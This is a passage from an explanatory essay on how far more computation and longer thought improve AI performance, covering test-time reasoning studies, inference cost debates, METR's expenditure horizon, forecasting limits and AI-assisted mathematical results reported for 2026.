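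Some of these lost answers were lucky guesses, because a right answer anywhere in the chain counts. GPQA questions have four options, and ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, though. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, which are very hard to guess blindly. In the tests with images, models also lost right answers more often when they had to write their own answer (24% of the questions they had solved at some point) than when they chose from a list (11%). Guessing would produce the opposite pattern.

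The last column shows what a model could score if it always stopped at the best point, but nobody can identify that point in advance. Caldarella and colleagues tried a simple rule on the image models: stop once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. With two steps, this cut the reasoning by 70%, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. That may be worthwhile if reasoning takes a lot of compute. However, the rule doesn't recover the lost answers, and it sometimes stops a model that would have corrected itself. No fixed length would work well either. Guan and colleagues found that the share of reasoning after the best point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between chains, even when the same model worked on the same question.

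A chain of reasoning that researchers cut short may also differ from one that the model expected to be short. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out in a review of such measures that someone who expects to work on a problem for a day will approach it differently from someone who expects to have a week. A model made to answer a third of the way through a long chain may therefore do worse than it would have if it had planned for that much time from the start.

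Testing models at different token budgets, to see whether accuracy falls at the largest ones, would give cleaner evidence. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fall on 60 mathematics problems, from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. But with one fixed answer to each problem, the score can only change in steps of about 1.7 points, so a 0.9-point drop is impossible and the figures can't be right as described.

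Models can overthink and still make gains as large as those in the Institute's study. McFadyen and colleagues limited each uninterrupted stretch of reasoning to 16,000 tokens, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The models used their millions of tokens across many such stretches, and they got credit for any right answer they found along the way.

### Many attempts, one answer

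Another way to use more computation is to have a model try the same problem many times from scratch. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*, measuring coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. According to METR, coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold, often by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

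AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries, and over 30% with a million. It needed a thousand times as many tries to roughly double the share of problems it solved.

Coverage is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. For problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and, separately, using another model to score the candidates. Both methods leveled off after a few hundred attempts.

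Voting stops helping because it removes the random part of a model's errors but leaves its consistent mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time, but adding more attempts to the vote makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any above-average answer as a success. Like Brown's figures, these apply only if someone can pick out the good attempt. On the other three tests, splitting added only 3 to 6 points, and it helped only when the total budget was large enough for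 each short attempt to make progress.

Newer models gained less from splitting their thinking into several short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This is some evidence that serial thinking is becoming more valuable as models improve, although 12 problems are too few to be sure.

### Rising costs or longer tasks?

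Training a model is a one-time expense, but the company running it pays for its thinking every time someone uses it. Ord therefore considers it very important that longer reasoning produced most of the improvement in his comparison of two Anthropic models, including 92% of the gain on a mock mathematics competition. Since the returns were roughly logarithmic, steady progress through longer reasoning requires exponentially growing spending on every question.

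Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) extends the argument to longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Leading models' horizons had been growing exponentially for years. Ord used a METR chart of horizon against spending to work out what each model costs per hour of human work replaced.

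At first, a model's horizon grew faster than the spending on it. Returns then began to diminish, and eventually more spending barely extended the horizon. Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point and $13 an hour where its curve flattened. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the $120 an hour for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that part of the growth in horizons came from spending that can't continue.

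Ord suspects that these hourly figures are several times too high for the OpenAI models, because METR estimated those models' prices from an older model's. The method also overstates the cost of a typical task at the horizon. It divides a cap on spending per task by the horizon reached under that cap, and the cap has to be high enough to pay for successes on much longer tasks, which help to raise the horizon.

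*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, raises the more basic objection that a longer task needs more work from anyone. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost is still the same fraction of the person's wage. In Redwood's account, spending becomes unsustainable only when that fraction rises.

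Redwood expects a typical model to go through both stages. Its costs grow in proportion to task length, as a person's do, up to some point, after which extra computation helps less and less. A better model mostly extends the proportional stage to longer tasks, and Redwood suspects that this accounts for most of the progress in 2025. Its graphs use invented data, so they clarify what to measure but don't settle the question.

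The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* has since measured something close to it: the fewest tokens that any agent needed to complete each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This minimum grows as a power of the time the task takes a skilled person, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens at an exponent of 1, but only five times as many at 0.7.

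That supports Redwood's view, at least for the cheapest successes. The data scatter widely around the trend, and the Institute has tested it only on software and hacking. The data also leave out tasks that no agent completed, so the long tasks that remain may be unusually easy for AI. The trend also combines the best runs of many models, so it doesn't describe what happens when a single model gets more tokens.

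The Institute estimated how the time horizon on hacking tasks changes with the token budget, this time requiring success 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A budget 20 times as large made the horizon seven times as long, so each doubling made it about 1.6 times as long on average. Returns diminish on this scale too, but much more slowly than on Humanity's Last Exam, where each doubling added about two points to a score that can't exceed 100.

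Falling prices complicate the argument further. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a similar rough estimate. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models may do better on tests than in real work.

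Lower prices shift the whole return curve without changing its shape. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same money buys about two to three more doublings of thought each year. Ord's concern therefore applies mainly to abilities when they first appear. If the fastest declines continue, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. But someone who always wants the best available answer would still face steeply rising costs.

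### People and agents with the same money

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares human and AI return curves directly. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would make as much progress as the agent does. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

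The hours of work needed to cut the record by 1% stayed surprisingly steady as it fell from three minutes to one and a half. But 1% of three minutes is 1.8 seconds, and 1% of one and a half minutes is 0.9 seconds, so by the end an hour of work saved about half as many seconds. The work was also done by a community of 38 people, who learned from each other, ran experiments and borrowed ideas from published research. METR didn't count the work that went into that research. A single person thinking alone might have run out of ideas much sooner.

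METR then had six AI agents try to beat a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 over five days on a single run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran the tests. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

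The newer agents kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains for each doubling. People's gains grew nearly linearly, so people were bound to overtake the agents eventually. Running the agent twice wouldn't have helped much because, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, the first run would already have taken the easy improvements.

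The agents' choice of experiments is consistent with this pattern. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes that accounted for only 50% to 60% of their speedup. One exception was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its training logs. The human contestants also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they more often found changes that would be useful for other models.

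The exact crossing points depend heavily on the estimate of what people need to spend. If they need only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it grows to $14,400. Experiments also made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so running them more economically could make the agents much cheaper. But METR doubts that this would let the agents get much further, because their curves had already become so flat.

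METR had already found the same pattern in RE-Bench (2024), which compared AI agents with human experts on machine learning research tasks. The agents did better than the experts on small budgets but worse on large ones. PaperBench (2025) also found this crossover. METR expects it to disappear eventually, leaving agents ahead at every budget. If that happened across all frontier AI research, such research would count as automated under many definitions, including those in several AI companies' safety policies.

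## How far can more thought improve a forecast?

Someone forecasting next year's election has to work from the evidence that exists now, whereas an AI agent stuck on a training record can run another experiment. This makes forecasting the clearest case of an absolute limit on what more thought can achieve, and simple examples show how high that limit is.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill.

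| Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The best forecast has an expected score of 0.21, so for someone who starts at 60%, perfect thought would save only 0.01. In general, if the evidence supports a probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

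*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error. More thought can reduce only the second term, and with diminishing returns. Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% reduces that term three times as much as moving it from 60% to 70%.

The irreducible error depends on the evidence, so new data can lower it. Suppose the family of one undecided member of parliament knows how she will vote, and phoning them would move the probability to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. The expected score would fall to 0.17. The call would therefore improve the forecast by 0.04, four times as much as perfect thought did.

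In practice, forecasters don't know what probability their evidence supports. They can check whether events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but passing this test doesn't prove that their forecasts are as good as the evidence allows. A better thinker with the same evidence might see that half of those events were 90% likely and the other half 50%, and so predict some of the variation that the first forecaster would attribute to chance.

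### Errors that double

In chaotic systems such as the weather, the ceiling gets lower the further ahead one looks, because small initial errors keep multiplying. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once it could be wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error grows to 0.2 degrees after two days, 0.4 after four, 0.8 after six, 1.6 after eight and 3.2 after ten. If *e* is the initial error and *E* the largest tolerable one, the forecast stays useful for

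*T* = 2 log₂(*E*/*e*) days

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Measuring ten times as precisely extends it by 6.6 days, and measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by just under 20.

More computation can help at first, because a better model adds less error and can combine many rough readings into a better estimate of the starting state. After that, the forecaster needs better measurements. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes this point about the weather, where forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Greater precision also helps less in the real atmosphere than in the formula, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Beyond that, they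 can still give the usual frequency of rain for the season, but more thought won't let them predict which days will be wet.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for politics. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in which chance at conception makes Hitler, Stalin and Mao girls instead of boys. Twentieth-century history would almost certainly have taken another course, but no analyst in 1880 could have said which.

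An agent that can act can partly get around this limit by steering a system it can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand. If deviations double every two days, they grow about 1.41 times a day. A controller that measures the system daily and removes half of the deviation leaves about 0.71 times the previous day's deviation, so the deviation shrinks. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle.

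This method requires very little foresight, but it needs fresh measurements and enough power to push the system, and thinking alone provides neither. Steering is also harder when the system contains people who may resist.

### Training, updating and time

The best evidence on human effort comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a given date. The project gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of training in probability and common biases. The training improved their accuracy by roughly 10%, which is a large gain for so little time.

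Volunteers who spent longer on their forecasts, or revised them more often, also tended to be more accurate. This is weaker evidence for the value of thought, because keen forecasters probably do more of everything, and people often revise a forecast after seeing news. More study can also raise confidence without improving accuracy, as it did for Oskamp's readers.

The project called its best performers superforecasters. Sotala reports that they scored 0.25 in the first year and the other forecasters 0.37, on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. On the scale in the table above, these scores are about 0.125 and 0.185. Luck exaggerates this gap, because the project chose the superforecasters partly for their first-year scores. But as a group they kept their lead in later years.

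Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other forecasters were 100 days ahead, but their accuracy still fell the further ahead they forecast. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell close to chance about five years out.

### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that irreducible error is high for many real-world tasks and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams using simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) disagrees with them on most things but proposes their prediction as a test. It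 suggests that if AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, they may be right about other skills too.

High irreducible error isn't enough to support the prediction, since, as Sotala points out, people could still be far from the limit. Most clearly are, if an hour's training makes a noticeable difference. The best teams may be much closer, but they could still be missing patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp. The economics blog Noahpinion calls such patterns "cloud laws" and gives the example of human language, which AI models learned to produce after linguists had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. It isn't known whether elections have such patterns.

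AI forecasters have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on the institute's test, ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

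The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have performed on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that they also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of superforecasters' accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, especially because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams.

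Systems can also do well on the market questions by staying close to the market price, which ForecastBench supplies. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between those two may be weak evidence about which could forecast better without seeing a price.

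The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with people by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and multiplies that by 100.

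| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that neither side had a statistically significant lead in the latest season, though the top four individuals were all human. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

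So far these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they also fit a rising curve that is just passing the human level in 2026. The small change between spring and summer could be the start of a plateau or just noise. Even if there were a modest lead, it would be hard to detect. Suppose each event in an independent series has a 70% chance of happening, and a perfect forecaster says 70% while a good one says 60%. The perfect forecaster scores 0.01 better on average, but on each question it scores either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. Its lead would take about 340 questions to reach twice the standard error, and the spring comparison with the professionals had 99.

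Comparisons with markets are also close. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on events still undecided on July 1. On the 54 questions with a matching price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three scored slightly better than the market. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly older models on 230 events, and all of them scored worse than the market, although traders may have had information missing from the models' news archive.

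AI's clearest advantage at present is the number of questions it can handle. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months by betting on many small mispricings. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken the easiest profits.

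### More thought or more news?

Most AI forecasters both search for news and reason about it, so their scores don't show how much each improves the forecast. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by running each model with and without search. The table converts some of their results to Brier scores.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
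| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Search improved the forecasts of all eight models. The improvement was closely related to how many pages a model read and had little to do with how well it forecast without search. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best without search, but it read less than one page per question, and GPT-6 Astra overtook it with search. A model that reads more also has more to reason about, so these results don't fully separate the effect of reading from the effect of reasoning.

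Ye and colleagues had models forecast the same event on several dates. Without access to news, the forecasts were no better near the end than at the start. With access, the average error fell by 0.071 (on the scale that runs to 2) when a lot of new evidence had appeared between dates, but by only 0.007 when little had. Thinking again about nearly the same evidence therefore improved the forecasts about a tenth as much as thinking about fresh evidence.

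The opposite experiment keeps the news the same and varies the reasoning. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots with the same instructions, one using a model's standard setting and the other a higher-reasoning version. The higher-reasoning bot won in all eight pairs. That would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent, but they weren't quite, because they all answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1 and the same news service, more reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where zero is the average bot. In a separate comparison of bots that shared one older model, Metaculus found no clear winner among the search services.

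Thought can therefore improve a forecast from given evidence, at least for models that start well below the ceiling. Comparing only two thinking settings can't show how quickly the gains shrink, but *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5 three thinking budgets to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Accuracy rose with each increase in budget, but by less the second time. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which asked models to estimate quantities instead of predicting events, found no significant relationship between reasoning effort and accuracy. Using a more capable model made much more difference.

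More information doesn't always help either. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents did their own reading and searching and predicted the results of small experiments they had designed. Their forecasts weren't measurably better than those of a model that saw only the original paper and the plans for the experiments. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, for example when models gave too much weight to rumors.

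On 76 of Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. Some of this is unavoidable, because even an ideal forecaster who correctly says 70% will score 0.49 on three questions in ten, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

Some of the failures, however, were plainly mistakes in reasoning. Models used one coin's production schedule as evidence about another coin, and gave more weight to an unofficial report of a launch date than to a newer official statement. More careful thought could have corrected both mistakes. In another case, the consensus box-office forecast for a film was too high, and the models followed it, treating the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes. It is hard to tell from one film whether a better thinker would have had good reason to favor the dissenting forecasts.

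## Which problems keep rewarding more thought?

Mathematical problems can keep rewarding thought because a mathematician usually lacks only an argument, which thought alone can supply, whereas a forecaster runs out of evidence. The reward may also come all at once at the end, so the return curve can look very different from the usual one, in which each extra hour adds less.

### All or nothing

A proof that is nine-tenths finished doesn't prove anything. Suppose a mathematician has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture each year, however many years have already gone by. The chance of success within *t* years is then 1 − 0.99*ᵗ*.

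| Years of work | Chance of a proof by then | Added by the latest year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 25 | 22% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 |

The last column falls slowly, and only because the work is more and more likely to be finished already. A mathematician who reaches the fiftieth year without a proof has as much to gain from the next year as from the first. Going from one year to two adds 1 point, while going from 50 years to 100 adds 24. If returns were logarithmic, both doublings would add the same amount.

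Returns can even increase. Suppose a proof needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each with a 1% chance per year. The first decade gives less than a 0.5% chance of a complete proof, but the tenth adds 3.7 percentage points, so someone who judged the project by its first decade would probably abandon it.

These examples assume that the mathematician is capable of finding the proof. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that the problem is within reach, and that if it is, each year brings a 10% chance of success. Every failed year is then evidence that the problem is out of reach. After *n* failed years, the probability that it is within reach is

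0.5 × 0.9*ⁿ* / (0.5 × 0.9*ⁿ* + 0.5)

| Failed years | Probability that the problem is within reach | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

If a year's work is worthwhile only when it has at least a 2% chance of success, this mathematician should give up after 14 failed years, whereas one who knew the problem was within reach should never give up. Doubt about whether the problem is within reach therefore makes returns diminish, even though the problem gets no harder.

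AI models' results on FrontierMath suggest that this kind of doubt is realistic. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled more than a hundred runs of various models from 2025. Together, the runs solved 165 of 290 problems and failed on the other 125. Most of the solved problems were within reach of more than one model, since at least two of the groups into which Epoch AI sorted the runs had solved 140 of them. Later models have done better, but rerunning the old ones would probably have added little.

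### When a little information is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero. If more information is ever worth having, its returns must therefore increase for a while before they can diminish.

In a similar but simple case, a doctor thinks illness A is 60% likely and illness B 40% likely. A test gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever illness the patient has. If *q* is below 60%, the doctor should treat for A whatever the result. If *q* is above 60%, the doctor should follow the test and will be right with probability *q*. Improving the test from a coin toss to 60% accuracy therefore doesn't help, but each further percentage point of accuracy raises the doctor's chance of being right by one point.

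Economists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Hector Chade and Edward Schlee (2002) extended it but found its conditions fairly restrictive. A doctor who starts out undecided between the two illnesses benefits from even a slightly informative test. How one measures the amount of information also matters. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of next year's rainfall has an expected squared error of 1, and the forecaster can collect independent observations, each as noisy as that estimate. After *n* observations the expected squared error is 1/(1 + *n*), so it falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3 and 1/4. Returns therefore diminish from the start.

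So a slow beginning isn't universal either, and is most likely when the thinker already strongly favors one answer or when the parts of an answer are useless until they fit together.

### Famous problems that fell in 2026

Some threshold problems in mathematics were solved in 2026 with a great deal of machine thought. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found that in a well-chosen square grid the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and he believed that no arrangement could make it grow much faster. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

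OpenAI had given the problem to a general-purpose reasoning model as part of a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of test-time compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the model found a solution only half the time even with the largest token budget. Mathematicians can check each attempt, so they need only one correct proof, and five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one 97% of the time. But OpenAI took these measurements on a problem it already knew the model could solve. For other problems in the collection, the success rate may have stayed at zero at every level of compute.

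On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It states that if the determinant that measures how such a map stretches space near each point is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed by computer that Alpöge's three-dimensional map violates the conjecture. They note that his announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model was at work during the World Cup final on July 19.

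OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the most detailed record of how long an AI system worked on a problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved in September that it could, about 88 hours after the first one started. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. The solution took roughly 130 billion output tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

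Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about a century of round-the-clock work, as much as a single mind running 10,000 times as fast as one agent would do in the same time. But the agents worked mostly in parallel, and no chain of reasoning could last longer than 88 hours. The total was probably also less than a century, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through.

The agents worked in parallel within each stage, but later stages built on earlier ones. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. When they solved it, OpenAI gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later, OpenAI used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to the others.

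### From the primes to class groups

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it. The computer-checkable proof is 17 million lines long, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs the day after the announcement.

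*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. His timeline covers about six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16, but we can't tell from it how much of that time the model spent thinking.

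Few people expected the proof. Williams reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Threshold problems are difficult to forecast because a thinker who is about to succeed may show as little progress as one who will never succeed.

In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in class groups, objects that measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in larger number systems. In this case, the conjecture predicts that the average size of one part of these groups is exactly 2. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how DeepMind's Cogentic system, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, reached the proof in steps. The best previous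 upper bound on the average, set in 2000, grew as a power of the size of the numbers involved. Cogentic first reduced this to a power of their logarithm and then to a constant. The research team pushed it to find the exact value, and it then proved that the average is 2.

Cogentic's agents explore several approaches at once in each round, and other agents check their drafts for errors. Even when a draft fails, the system keeps any intermediate result that survives checking and records dead ends. A failed round can therefore raise the chance of success in the next, unlike a failed year in the first table, which doesn't improve the chances in later years.

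### Longer thought or better thinkers?

The Erdős result depended partly on persistence. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because, as Understanding AI quotes him, that kind of technique "consumes much time and frequently doesn't work out". He was probably right to stop, given what else he could do with his time. An AI model could continue without giving up as much other work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Tsimerman said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

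Knowledge mattered too, because few people who cared about the geometric question also knew the necessary number theory. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. A good hint can replace a lot of searching, so the older model may have needed a single idea more than it needed extra time.

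For the harder problems, better models were clearly part of the explanation. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort partly because a new internal model had done so much better than earlier ones, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version midway. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. The successful attempt three months later used an unreleased model, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), which credits "judicious and patient prompting". By then Alpöge and Claude could also build on ideas from October. The model, the starting point and the amount of work all changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

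A better model can move a problem from out of reach to within reach in the second table. More time can do this only if the thinker learns something along the way. Once a problem is within reach, more thinking can help a great deal, as it did for the Erdős conjecture.

The record also consists mostly of successes. OpenAI's agents worked on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens in total. About 170 billion of those went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reports solving only Euler among them. OpenAI stopped the other attempts early to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they don't show that more thought would have failed. But any estimate of the average return on long thought has to include them.

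### Thought that makes later thought easier

After Cogentic finished its proof, the mathematician Carlo Pagano, DeepMind's human collaborator, studied it and extracted a general method. He gave the method to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of a classic theorem from 1971 and several new results. In cases like this, thinking about one problem makes further thought about others more productive.

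Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the extreme version of this process, in which an AI uses its thought to improve its own ability to think. He argues that the central question is how large the returns are. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew only severalfold over a few million years, yet modern humans can do far more than early hominids could. If better brains had brought sharply diminishing returns, he argues, the later improvements should have achieved much less.

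In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) doubts that such growth could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because research spending rose so much. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems cause it regardless of who works on them.

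Both men could be right about their evidence, because research can get harder while progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of a thinker's ability takes a year, and each later doubling requires a fixed multiple of the previous one's work. The last column assumes a thinker with twice the ability works twice as fast.

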